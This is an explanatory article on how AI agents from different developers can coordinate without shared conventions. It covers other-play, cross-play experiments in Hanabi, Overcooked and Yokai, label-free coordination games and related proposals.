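# Can AI agents from different developers coordinate without a shared convention for breaking ties?

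## What is a tie between agents, and why do independently built agents fail to break it?

Two delivery robots from different makers meet head-on in a hospital corridor. If both keep to their own right, or both keep to their own left, they pass each other. If one keeps right and the other keeps left, they end up at the same wall and block each other. Neither maker cares which side the robots use, and nothing in the corridor makes one side better. The robots face a tie, a situation in which two or more joint choices are equally good and the agents must settle on the same one.

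Philosophers and economists have studied such situations among people since the 1960s, and machine learning researchers now study them among AI agents. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars from several firms, which meet in unfamiliar traffic situations every day. Their designers cannot settle each case in advance.

A tie is one kind of coordination problem. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used that term for situations in which agents choose separately, their interests mostly coincide, and at least two combinations of choices are stable. He called a combination stable if each agent would do worse by changing its own choice and nobody would gain if some other single agent changed. If there is only one such combination, each agent can usually work out its part from the payoffs. The difficulty arises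 when there are two, because each agent's best choice then depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do.

The corridor is a tie because it has a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs of a problem unchanged. Swapping "left" and "right" for both robots gives the same corridor problem. Hu and colleagues define a symmetry as a one-to-one mapping φ of a problem's states, actions and observations onto themselves. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, the mapping must satisfy P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a), and the same must hold for rewards and observations. Some symmetries also exchange the agents.

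An agent that knows only the rules and payoffs cannot single out one of two symmetric options. It needs a label, meaning a name, number, position or ordering that both agents can use to refer to the same option. "Left" and "right" are labels if both developers use the words for the same directions.

People settle many ties by convention. A convention is one of several equally good rules, which people follow because they expect others to follow it. Americans drive on the right because other Americans do, and driving on the left would work just as well if everybody switched. A convention needs some history, but a focal point can work at a first meeting. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gave this name to an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. When he asked people to name heads or tails and try to match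 a partner, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, although heads paid no more.

### Matching problems and splitting problems

In a matching problem, the agents must choose the same option, as when two people who want to meet must pick the same restaurant. In a splitting problem, they must choose different options or roles. Lewis gives the example of a telephone call that cuts off. If both people call back, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, they stay disconnected. Campers looking for firewood also face a splitting problem, because two who walk in the same direction search the same ground.

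The distinction matters because a deterministic agent always gives the same output for the same input. Two copies that see the same options from the same position will make the same choice, so they succeed at every matching problem and fail at every splitting problem. Both call back or both wait, and they will do the same on a second attempt unless what they observe has changed. Two agents from different developers, each with an arbitrary fixed choice between two options, should succeed at either kind of problem about half the time. Buying all one's robots from a single supplier may therefore guarantee failure at splitting problems, even if it solves matching problems.

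Lewis warned that the line between the two kinds depends on how one describes the actions. In his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, local calls used to cut off after three minutes, and residents came to follow the rule that the original caller calls back. The two parties do different things if their actions are described as "calling back" and "waiting", but the same thing if both are described as "calling back if and only if one placed the call". The second description helps only because each party knows who placed the call. For artificial agents, then, much depends on whether they can observe a difference between themselves that a common rule could refer to.

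In the corridor, the robots have to take opposite walls, one east and one west, but each can do this by keeping to its own right. Two copies of one product can both follow that rule, so they pass each other every time. Suppose the corridor narrows halfway along to a gap that admits one robot. If two copies reach it from opposite ends at the same moment, one has to go first, but neither can see anything that determines which.

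### Why an agent trained with itself adopts an arbitrary rule

Developers often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen so far, to raise the score the copies earn together.

In the corridor, an untrained policy moves more or less at random, but suppose it goes right slightly more often than left. Its partner is a copy with the same bias, so going right succeeds slightly more often. Training strengthens whatever succeeds, so the bias grows until the policy always goes right. A separate run that started with a slight bias to the left would end with a policy that always goes left. Both policies score perfectly in training, so the developer sees no sign of trouble. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues,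 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Robots from separate self-play runs would learn one swerve or the other at random and crash half the time when they met.

Self-play had its best-known successes in chess, Go and poker, where this problem does not arise. In a two-player zero-sum game, all optimal policies are interchangeable, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, so an arbitrary habit does no harm against an optimal opponent. In a cooperative game, two policies can each be optimal when paired with a copy of themselves but useless when paired with each other.

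Cross-play brings the failure to light. It tests together agents that were produced independently. For two players, researchers take the first player from one trained pair and the second player from another, then do the reverse, and average the two scores. A small example from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, shows how far the two scores can come apart. Two agents choose at the same time, and both receive the number in the cell:

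| | B takes action 1 | B takes action 2 | B takes action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| A takes action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| A takes action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Actions 1 and 2 are like the two sides of the corridor, and action 3 is like slowing down, which takes some extra time but prevents a crash whatever the other robot does. Swapping actions 1 and 2 for both agents leaves the table unchanged, but swapping action 3 with any other action changes it.

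A pair can reach the highest self-play score, 2, by always taking either action 1 or action 2, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one over the other. In a large population of such agents, half of all pairings will share a convention and earn 2, while the other half will earn −2, for an average of 0. Agents that always take action 3 earn 1 in every pairing. Selecting agents by their self-play score would favour the ones that do worse with strangers.

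The same table shows how sure an agent must be of its partner before following a convention is worth the risk. Suppose the partner takes action 1 with probability q and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 then earns 2q − 2(1 − q), or 4q − 2, on average, which exceeds the guaranteed payoff of 1 only when q is above three quarters. The population as a whole needs more agreement than this, because its average includes the minority's losses. If a share q of the agents always takes action 1 and the rest always take action 2, the average payoff over all pairings is 2(2q − 1)², which exceeds 1 only when more than about 85% of the agents follow the same convention.

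### Three games that researchers use as tests

Most of the experimental evidence comes from three cooperative games.

Hanabi is a card game in which players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. They must play cards of each colour in ascending order, to a maximum of 25 points, and may tell each other about their cards only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Much of the skill lies in using these hints to convey something more, such as "play this card now", and many different codes for doing so would work equally well.

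Overcooked V2 puts two cooks in a small kitchen, where they fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver dishes for a shared reward. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a layout in which only one cook sees the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries.

In Yokai, players take turns peeking at face-down cards and moving them, aiming to group them by colour. They can also leave hints for each other. Researchers use versions with 9 and 16 cards, and with perfect or imperfect memory.

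Agents trained by ordinary self-play do badly with agents from other training runs in all three games. Using a standard training algorithm, Forkel and colleagues measured 24.51 points in two-player Hanabi when agents played with their own training partners, and 15.45 when they played with agents from other runs. With five players, the score fell from 24.09 to 0.32. These figures come from one setting of the algorithm, and a different setting nearly closed the gap. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists comparable figures for the other two games. On one Overcooked V2 layout, self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with agents from other runs. In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, the scores were 7.5 and 1.6.

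A low average in cross-play does not prove that conventions clashed. The paper *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) showed that agents can also fail because a stranger leads them into situations they never met in training. In its "button game", one player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button lights a bulb whose number is odd for one animal and even for the other. The second player can always tell the animal from the bulb's number, so the game contains no tie. Agents from separate self-play runs still failed together, because each had learned to read only the bulbs that its own partner used.

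The original version of Overcooked suffered largely from this second problem. On a layout called Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play was 61 points. It shrank to 8 when Gessler and colleagues started training episodes from situations that arise between strangers, even though no two policies ever trained together. On the Overcooked V2 layout where agents had scored 154 with their own partners and −55 across runs, the same method produced scores of 156 and −17, so unfamiliarity does not fully explain the gap there. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, examined individual pairings on that layout and found that self-play agents were either highly compatible or incompatible. This is the pattern one would expect from a tie, because a pair either shares a convention or does not.

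All these figures are for inter-seed cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. Agents from different companies will usually differ in much more than the random seed used in training, so Chirra and colleagues treat a high inter-seed score as necessary but not sufficient for coordination with unfamiliar agents.

### What can break a tie

Unequal payoffs are the simplest way to break a tie. If a trolley stands along one wall of the corridor, both robots can work out from the layout alone which way round is quicker. Lewis observed that an option can also stand out by being uniquely bad, and action 3 in the table is easy to find partly because no other action resembles it. Other-play, which trains an agent with partners whose choices have been randomly relabelled, uses differences like these.

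When the payoffs are equal, agents can use shared labels to break the tie. A sign that reads "keep right" is enough if both robots can read it. A rule such as "take the first charging point on the list" also works if both have the list in the same order, but even two copies of one agent may go to different chargers if their lists are ordered differently. Focal points also depend on labels, since people favor heads over tails only if they know the phrase "heads or tails."

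Chance can also separate the options, provided that the agents have a shared history that preserves the result. Two blocked robots can each pick a side at random, try again until they get past, and then use the same sides the next time they meet. But it may be unclear what counts as doing the same thing again. In an example from Lewis, I telephoned you yesterday, the line failed, and I called back. Today you telephone me and the line fails again. I can follow yesterday's precedent either by calling back, because I did so then, or by waiting for you to call back, because the original caller did so then.

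Agents that can exchange messages can agree on a side, but they need a shared language and a way to decide whose proposal counts if they propose opposite sides at the same moment. Deciding that is itself a splitting problem, because exactly one agent has to give way.

Roles assigned from outside are especially useful in splitting problems, because they supply the difference that identical agents lack. A traffic light does this for drivers at a crossing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Convention* (2007) calculates the value of an outside signal for two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other restaurant, and 0 if they don't meet. If they randomise separately, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change, each gets 2/3 on average. If they both follow a single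 coin toss that both can see, each gets 1.5 on average.

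## What is the best that agents can do in one attempt when nothing is labelled?

Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers, without seeing or hearing each other. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers carry no numbers, and the strangers may not see them in the same order. Neither can do better than pull one at random, so they match one time in ten and earn 0.1 points on average.

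Now suppose that one of the ten levers pays 0.9 instead of 1. The strangers can now earn nine times as much as before, even though one outcome pays less and none pays more. If both pick at random among the nine levers that still pay 1, they earn 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they earn 0.9, and both can find it because no other lever has that payoff.

Hu and colleagues used this game to introduce other-play, which trains agents to look for options like the odd lever. Self-play never leads to that lever, because two copies of the same agent can earn 1 by settling on any one of the other levers.

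The odd lever would be worth pulling even if it paid much less. If it pays r, and each agent pulls it with probability p and otherwise picks at random among the other nine, they earn rp² + (1 − p)²/9 on average. This curve dips in the middle and is highest at either p = 0 or p = 1, so the agents should pull the odd lever either never or always. Always pulling it earns more whenever r is greater than 1/9, so a lever that pays 0.2 is still worth pulling.

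The same reasoning applies to groups of identical levers. If a group has k levers, each with reward r, two strangers who both choose from it at random get r/k on average. With eight levers that give 1 and two that give 0.9, they should choose from the two, because their average reward is then 0.45 rather than 0.125. In games of this kind, agents without labels do best by choosing from the group with the highest r/k.

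### The other-play objective

Most problems are harder to sort into groups than a row of levers, so other-play starts from the set of the problem's symmetries, which Hu and colleagues call Φ. In the game with the odd lever, Φ contains all 362,880 ways of rearranging the nine equal levers while leaving the odd lever in place. In Hanabi, Φ contains the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. The numbers on the cards are not interchangeable, because their order matters and the deck holds three 1s of each colour but only one 5.

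A symmetry also turns one policy into another. Let π(a | τ) be the probability that a policy takes action a after the agent has seen and done τ. For a symmetry φ, the relabelled policy φ(π) satisfies

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ).

If π always pulls lever 3, and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(π) always pulls lever 7.

Let J(π¹, π²) be the average total reward when player 1 follows π¹ and player 2 follows π². Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π¹, π²). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest value of

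J_OP(π) = E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where E is the average over symmetries φ drawn from Φ with equal probability. In other words, an agent has to do well with a partner that follows the same kind of strategy but may have made its arbitrary choices differently.

In the lever game, the policy "always pull lever 3" scores 1 in self-play but 1/9 in other-play, because the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine equal levers. "Always pull the odd lever" scores 0.9 in both.

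The objective can also lead agents to give up points for information instead of relying on a code. In a small game that Forkel and colleagues describe, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the pair 10 points for guessing which it is and loses them 10 for guessing wrong. Alice can send one of two signals, "on" or "off", for free. She can also give up 3 points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents agree on a code for the two signals and score 10. With a relabelled partner, who may read the code backwards, the same policy scores 0 on average. Showing Bob the animal scores 7 with any partner, so other-play agents do that.

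### Why the objective matches the situation of separate developers

The formula relabels only player 2, but two developers working separately may each make arbitrary choices. Hu and colleagues prove that relabelling both players gives the same result.

The first step of the proof is to relabel both players with the same symmetry φ₁. The game is the same after relabelling, so J(π¹, φ₂(π²)) = J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²)), where φ₁φ₂ means applying φ₂ and then φ₁. This holds for every φ₁, so it also holds on average over a random φ₁.

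The other step uses the fact that applying a fixed symmetry to every member of Φ only reorders the set. In the corridor, for instance, Φ has two members: "swap left and right" and "leave them alone". If φ₁ is the swap, then φ₁φ₂ is the swap when φ₂ leaves things alone, and leaves things alone when φ₂ is the swap. If φ₂ is a fair draw, so is φ₁φ₂, whatever φ₁ may be. A single independent draw can therefore take its place:

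J_OP(π) = E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁φ₂(π²))] = E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))] = J(π_Φ).

The last term, J(π_Φ), is the score when each player independently draws a symmetry before the game and then follows the relabelled policy throughout. Hu and colleagues call this strategy a uniform mixture.

They then argue that other-play is the best rule for developers to agree on. They define a learning rule as a procedure that takes the description of a game and returns a policy. If the description has no labels, the rule cannot favour one version of a policy over its relabelled versions, so it must return each version with equal probability. Two developers who use such a rule will therefore earn J(π_Φ) for some policy π, and other-play picks the π that maximises this value.

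Hu and colleagues also claim that a developer whose partner uses other-play cannot gain by switching from other-play to another learning rule. In the lever game, for example, an agent whose partner pulls the odd lever earns nothing by pulling any other. They call a pair of rules a meta-equilibrium if neither developer can gain by switching alone, and they claim that other-play is the best one. Treutlein and colleagues later showed that Hu and colleagues' proof assumes a single best policy.

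When the best policy involves chance, it is less obvious that an agent has no reason to deviate. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in games where all players receive the same payoff, if the players use symmetric strategies and no small change that preserves the symmetry would help them, then no player can gain by deviating alone. To see why with two players, suppose that one could gain by switching to another strategy. Both players could then switch to it with a small probability ε. The gain from one player switching alone would be proportional to ε, while both would switch at once only with probability ε², so for a small enough ε the pair would come out ahead. That contradicts the assumption that no small symmetric change would help.

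A stable outcome can still be a poor one, especially in a splitting problem. Suppose the two identical robots at the narrow gap earn 1 if exactly one enters, 0 if both wait and −1 if they collide. If they must use the same policy, the best they can do is enter with probability 1/3, which earns 1/3 on average. Neither can improve on this alone, because entering and waiting both earn 1/3 against such a partner. They would earn 1 if one always entered and the other always waited, but each would need to know which robot it was. Emmons and colleagues found broad classes of games like this, in which players who randomise could do better by changing their strategies together and in different ways.

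The 2020 version of other-play does not handle this case, because its symmetries exchange actions, states and observations but not players. "Player 1 enters first" would count as a solution even if the robots had no information about which of them was player 1. Treutlein and colleagues extended the objective to symmetries that exchange players. The best policy under the extended objective may have to randomise, as it does at the gap.

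### Training in relabelled worlds

To train agents on this objective, a developer can keep an existing self-play algorithm and change only how each agent's observations and actions are labelled. At the start of each practice game, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent separately and uses it to relabel what that agent sees and does. The game itself stays the same, so this has the same effect as pairing differently relabelled policies.

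In Hanabi, for example, one agent may see blue cards as "red" and give a hint about them, which its partner may see as a hint about "green" cards. The colours change again in the next practice game, so the agents cannot learn a rule such as "a red hint means discard your first card". They can still learn to use the literal meaning of a hint, which is that certain cards share a colour and belong to a particular pile.

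Some arbitrary codes still work when the colours are rearranged. Number hints reach the partner unchanged, so the agents can still give them hidden meanings. They can also agree that a hint about any colour means "play your fifth card", since that rule doesn't depend on which colour is named. Hu and colleagues found this colour code in one of their trained agents.

The first test of other-play was the lever game, with 30 training runs for each algorithm. Other-play agents settled on the odd lever and scored 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs. Self-play agents scored 1 in training but failed with partners from other runs.

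### The 2020 results in Hanabi

Hanabi was a much harder test. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reported that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly more than zero points together. Hu and colleagues trained agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, the strongest learning method for Hanabi self-play at the time. They tested it with and without other-play, and with and without an auxiliary task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

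They trained 12 agents with each of these four methods, using four network designs and three training runs per design. The designs differed in the number of layers and in whether some information could bypass the network's memory. They then paired agents trained with the same method, and each pairing played 10,000 games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
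| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| Base method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| Base method with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the base method's cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely changed its self-play score. But the auxiliary task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised cross-play even more. Hu and colleagues explain that it encourages agents to act on the literal content of hints and on confident predictions. Adding other-play to the auxiliary task raised cross-play by another 4.4 points. Much of the original failure may therefore have come from agents relying on obscure codes of any kind, rather than from clashing choices of colour alone.

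The behaviour of the agents fits this account. One base agent hinted at one colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took it as an instruction to play the second. Other-play removed such codes. One of the agents it produced mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what a later number hint meant. Agents with the simplest network design scored almost as well with each other as with their own partners, but larger networks developed more varied strategies and coordinated less well.

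Hu and colleagues also tried three other approaches that had seemed promising, including k-level reasoning and cognitive hierarchies. In k-level reasoning, the first agent learns to play with a random partner, the second learns to play with the first, and so on. Agents from different runs scored 6.87 together after nine levels and 2.05 after ten. In cognitive hierarchies, each new agent trains with all the earlier ones, and these agents never scored above 2.5 in cross-play.

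K-level reasoning goes wrong in the lever game. With a partner that picks at random among all ten levers, each of the nine levers worth 1 yields 0.1 on average, and the odd lever yields 0.09. The first agent therefore learns to pull one of the nine, and each later agent copies that choice. The first agent in another run may learn to pull a different one.

The third approach trained a group of four agents with one another. Two such groups scored about 20 points when they played together, but largely because their agents seldom gave colour hints. When the agents did give colour hints, the two groups used them in very different ways.

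Other methods have since overtaken these results. Forkel and colleagues reached 24.45 in two-player Hanabi cross-play without giving the agents any information about symmetries, using a standard algorithm with an unusually large bonus for keeping the agents' choices random during training. Other-play does poorly on newer tests. Chirra and colleagues list its scores on six Overcooked V2 layouts, where agents from different runs earned between −11 and 62 together. Programs written by language models earned at least 120 on each layout. In nine-card Yokai, other-play agents with perfect memory scored 4.8 across runs, and those with imperfect memory scored 0 even with their own partners.

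### The test with people

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play agent and one with an agent trained by self-play, in random order and without being told anything about either. To limit the role of luck, they used each shuffled deck for two games, one with each agent, played by different people.

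People scored 15.75 points on average with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but kept the points they had earned by then. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, equally well on 2 and worse on 3, which would be unlikely if the two agents were equally good (p = 0.004).

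Before the test, the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs of its own method, so it was far from the worst self-play agent. Evidently, a good score with other AI agents did not guarantee a good score with people.

The experiment was small and leaves open how good a partner the other-play agent was. Siu, Peña and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* that people played only one game with each agent, and that the experiment focused on game score and did not consider how expert each player was. The comparison also used a weak baseline, since a hand-written program from 2017 had already averaged about 15 points with people. In their own experiment with 29 people, Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in score between games played with the other-play agent and games played with a different hand-written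 program.

### What other-play assumes

Someone has to give the algorithm a list of the problem's symmetries, and Forkel and colleagues call this requirement its "big drawback". In Hanabi, the list follows from the rules, but few real tasks come with one. Treutlein and colleagues note that finding all the symmetries of a problem is as hard as deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure.

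A mistake in the list can bring back the original failure without warning. Suppose a developer overlooks that lever 4 is interchangeable with the other eight. The algorithm then treats lever 4 as unique, and since it is worth 1, the agent learns to pull it. The agent scores 1 in training, which is higher than the 0.9 it would have scored with a correct list, so the mistake looks like an improvement. If another developer overlooks lever 6 instead, the two agents will never pull the same lever.

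*Expected Return Symmetries* points out that other-play is the same as self-play if the list contains only the trivial relabelling, which changes nothing. At the other extreme, if the list makes every policy interchangeable with every other, other-play trains an agent to play with a partner that acts at random. The paper proposes learning the list by searching for relabellings that turn one optimal policy into another, even if they alter the rules of the game. Agents trained with such lists coordinated better than agents trained with the true symmetries. However, the learned relabellings are approximate, and Forkel and colleagues caution that the search may miss some true symmetries.

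Some ties don't involve a symmetry, which is one reason to go beyond true symmetries. For example, two agents might earn 1 point now if both choose A, or 1 point a moment later if both choose B. The options differ, so swapping them is not a symmetry, but the totals are equal, and other-play gives the agents no reason to prefer either one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* makes the general point that other-play can help only to the extent that the problem has symmetries.

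Other-play also assumes that both developers use it. An agent that pulls the odd lever earns nothing with a self-play partner, which will have settled on one of the nine equal levers. Treutlein and colleagues observe that the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pick among those nine at random. But if the partner uses other-play with probability q and self-play otherwise, the odd lever earns 0.9q on average and any other lever earns (1 − q)/9, so the odd lever is better once q exceeds about 11%. The threshold is low because self-play partners are spread over nine levers, so an agent has little chance of matching them anyway.

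Developers who agree on other-play will still write different code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by building 22 versions of other-play for Yokai, which differed in details such as the network's type and depth, its starting weights and how training adjusted them. They discarded 11 versions whose agents did badly even with their own partners. Among the other 11, agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, a difference well within the margin of error.

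This suggests that developers can coordinate through other-play without sharing code. But one team wrote all the versions for one game, using one base algorithm, so they probably varied less than versions written by separate companies would.

Finally, other-play training can help only if some policies score higher than others. With ten equal levers, every rearrangement of the levers is a symmetry, so a randomly relabelled partner pulls each lever with probability 1/10, whatever its original policy. Every policy therefore has an other-play score of exactly 0.1, which training cannot improve.

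No other learning rule could do better. Without labels, any rule is equally likely to lead an agent to each of the ten levers, so two agents choosing independently will match one time in ten. For n equal options the limit is 1/n, which is one half for the two sides of the corridor and one in a thousand for a thousand identical charging points.

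## Does agreeing on a training method remove the tie?

Other-play is a sound recommendation when a problem has a single best policy under its objective, because every developer who uses it should then arrive at that policy. But some problems have several best policies, so two developers can both use other-play correctly and still build agents that fail to coordinate with each other.

Treutlein and colleagues found this flaw by defining exactly what it means for developers to share a method but no labels. Their definition, called the label-free coordination game, treats the developers as players who each choose a learning algorithm.

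The game starts from an underlying problem, such as the corridor. Each developer receives a separate copy, with the states, actions, observations and agents renumbered at random. The developer trains a complete team on that copy, keeps one member and discards the rest. The agents that remain then play the original problem together once, and every developer receives the score. For two developers with algorithms σ₁ and σ₂, the expected score is

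U(σ₁, σ₂) = E[J(f₁(π₁)¹, f₂(π₂)²)].

Here π₁ is the team policy that σ₁ returns for the first developer's copy, and f₁ translates it back into the original labels. The superscripts show which member of each team plays, and E averages over the random renumbering and the randomness in training. The aim is to find one algorithm that gives the highest U when everybody uses it.

Suppose two agents earn a point for pulling the same lever. In a copy of this problem, the lever numbers are swapped for the second agent only, so the agents earn the point by pulling levers with different numbers. A rule such as "pull lever 1" is therefore useless. Agreeing on a random seed does not help either, because relabeling the levers changes the training data, which probably has the same effect as changing the seed.

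### Two good policies that fail together

The flaw shows up in a game with two agents, two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they pull different ones. Between rounds, each sees which lever the other pulled.

In the first round the two agents can only choose at random, so they match half the time and earn 0 on average. If they don't match, they face a splitting problem, because exactly one of them has to change levers. If each stays with its own lever with probability p, they earn −(2p − 1)² on average in the second round. Their best choice is p = 1/2, which earns 0 on average.

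If the agents do match, the lever they both pulled now stands out, and they can both repeat it. But they can equally well both switch, because there is only one other lever.

| Policies | Total after a match | Average total after a mismatch | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both repeat after a match | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both switch after a match | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| One repeats, the other switches | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

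Other-play does not break the tie between repeating and switching. Each relabelling lasts for the whole game, so renaming the levers does not change whether an agent repeats or switches. Both policies score 0.5, the maximum under the other-play objective. If a share q of training runs produces agents that repeat and the rest produce agents that switch, the average score over all pairings is ½(2q − 1)², which is 0 for an even split.

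Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the same flaw may explain why one version of other-play scored about 8 points lower in Hanabi when its agents played with partners from other training runs, but they did not test this in Hanabi.

### Ranking the tied policies

The proposed fix adds a shared way to rank policies that are equally good under other-play. Each developer trains several policies, scores them with the same small neural network, and keeps the one with the highest score. The network turns each record of play into a number, much as a hash function turns a file into a short code. Its weights are random numbers generated from a seed that all the developers share.

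The records contain labels, so a program first renumbers everything in order of appearance, with the first lever becoming 0 and the next new lever becoming 1. Two agents that both pull the left lever twice produce 0, 0, 0, 0, and so do two agents that both pull the right lever twice. Two agents that both pull one lever and then both switch to the other produce 0, 0, 1, 1. The program also averages over different orderings of the agents and over many games between randomly relabelled players. Since every developer uses the same network, they should all rank repeating above switching, or all rank switching above repeating.

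Treutlein and colleagues proved that this procedure is optimal in the label-free game if the ranking has a unique winner and does not depend on labels. A developer also cannot gain by abandoning it while the others keep using it. The best achievable score is the other-play score, which is 0.5 in the two-round game.

To test the repair, they trained 320 policies on that game. About 51% belonged to one kind and 49% to the other. They then divided the policies among ten simulated developers and varied how many each could rank:

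| Policies ranked by each developer | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary other-play) | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 8 or more | 0.50 |

Developers need several policies because they can choose the top-ranked kind only if one of their runs produced it. With two policies each, about a quarter of developers will have only the other kind. The formula above then gives an average of 0.125, close to the measured 0.14.

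A second test used three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds, the agents earn 1 if they both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 otherwise. In the last round, they earn 1 if agent 1 pulls lever 3, whatever agent 2 does. This extra task distinguishes the agents, so a policy can assign one of them to change levers after a mismatch. Training runs differed in which agent changed levers and in whether to repeat or switch after a match, which produced four incompatible kinds of policy. Ranking 32 policies per developer raised the cross-play score from 0.90 to 1.97, out of a possible 2.

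### Sharing ideas but not code

Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless judged their optimal solution unsatisfactory, because the shared ranking is arbitrary. They consider it more reasonable to repeat a lever after a match than to switch, but only 4 of the 20 random networks they tried ranked repeating higher. With any of the other 16, every developer's agents would abandon a lever right after it worked. Those agents would do well together but badly with a partner that repeats.

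The shared network is therefore a convention, since any other suitable network would work as well if everybody used it. It is an efficient convention because a single agreement can cover many problems. Treutlein and colleagues accept that a central authority could recommend such a ranking in some settings. But they set out to study agents that coordinate without arbitrary arrangements, and the best solution to their formal problem is itself an arbitrary arrangement.

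They also object to some of the policies being ranked. In the three-lever game, the choice of which agent should change levers after a mismatch seems arbitrary, so they would prefer both agents to choose at random. Other-play never learns to randomise, because a team with an assigned agent earns 2 and a team that randomises earns 1.5. But the assignment helps only if developers tend to assign the same agent. If developers are evenly divided, their agents gain 1 in half of these cases and lose 1 in the other half, which is no better on average than choosing at random.

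Treutlein and colleagues therefore proposed a revised problem. Developers can agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but they cannot share random seeds, parameters or code. For example, they could agree that agents should repeat what worked, but they could not share the weights of a ranking network. Each developer then writes its own program and trains an agent on a randomly chosen problem.

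This version is hard to define formally because the line between an idea and a detail is vague. Developers who agree on the idea "prefer the simpler policy" may still choose different policies if they measure simplicity differently. If they also agree on the measure, they have agreed on a ranking function again. Banning code isn't enough either, because people can state arbitrary rules in plain words, such as "prefer the policy whose English name comes first in the alphabet", which would select "repeat" over "switch".

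Some work on language models comes close to the revised problem. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave models from different developers the same plain-language statement of general coordination principles. They tested its effect in a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice must give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. The models often relied on incompatible codes without the statement, but consistently chose to show the animal when they had it.

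### Changing what counts as a symmetry

Another possible remedy is a broader definition of symmetry, so that a method treats repeating and switching as versions of the same policy. A theory by the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten of how to choose between equilibria allows this. In the lever game, their theory permits separate relabellings in each round.

Treutlein and colleagues show that this definition goes too far. In the two-round game with ten levers instead of two, "switch" does not identify a single lever after a match, because there are nine others. Repeating is therefore the only good option, and other-play finds it. But if the second round can have its own relabelling, the lever that worked no longer stands out, so the agents must choose at random in both rounds, which earns −1.6 on average instead of −0.7. Agents under this definition also could not learn the meaning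 of each other's messages over time.

*Expected Return Symmetries* finds relabellings by search, and these learned symmetries also broaden the definition. In the earlier example, two agents earn the same by both choosing A now or both choosing B later. Suppose they can also earn 0.9 by both choosing C. Other-play with the true symmetries may settle on A in one run and B in another. If the search finds that A and B are interchangeable, other-play will choose C.

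The two-lever game has no equivalent of C. Swapping the levers' labels in the second round only would show that the choice between repeating and switching is arbitrary. But if training included this swap, the partner would be equally likely to do either, and no policy could average more than 0, which other-play agents already earn when they are evenly divided between the two. Learned symmetries can therefore help agents avoid a tie when there is a good alternative, but they cannot break the tie.

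### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, introduced by Hu et al. in 2021, changes how agents interpret each other's past actions. In self-play, Bob learns what Alice's signals mean from how she uses them, and Alice learns to use them from how Bob responds, so the two can settle on any code. Off-belief learning instead trains a new policy π₁ on the assumption that all past actions came from a fixed reference policy π₀ and future actions will come from π₁. Developers usually start with a π₀ that acts at random, which they can specify without labels.

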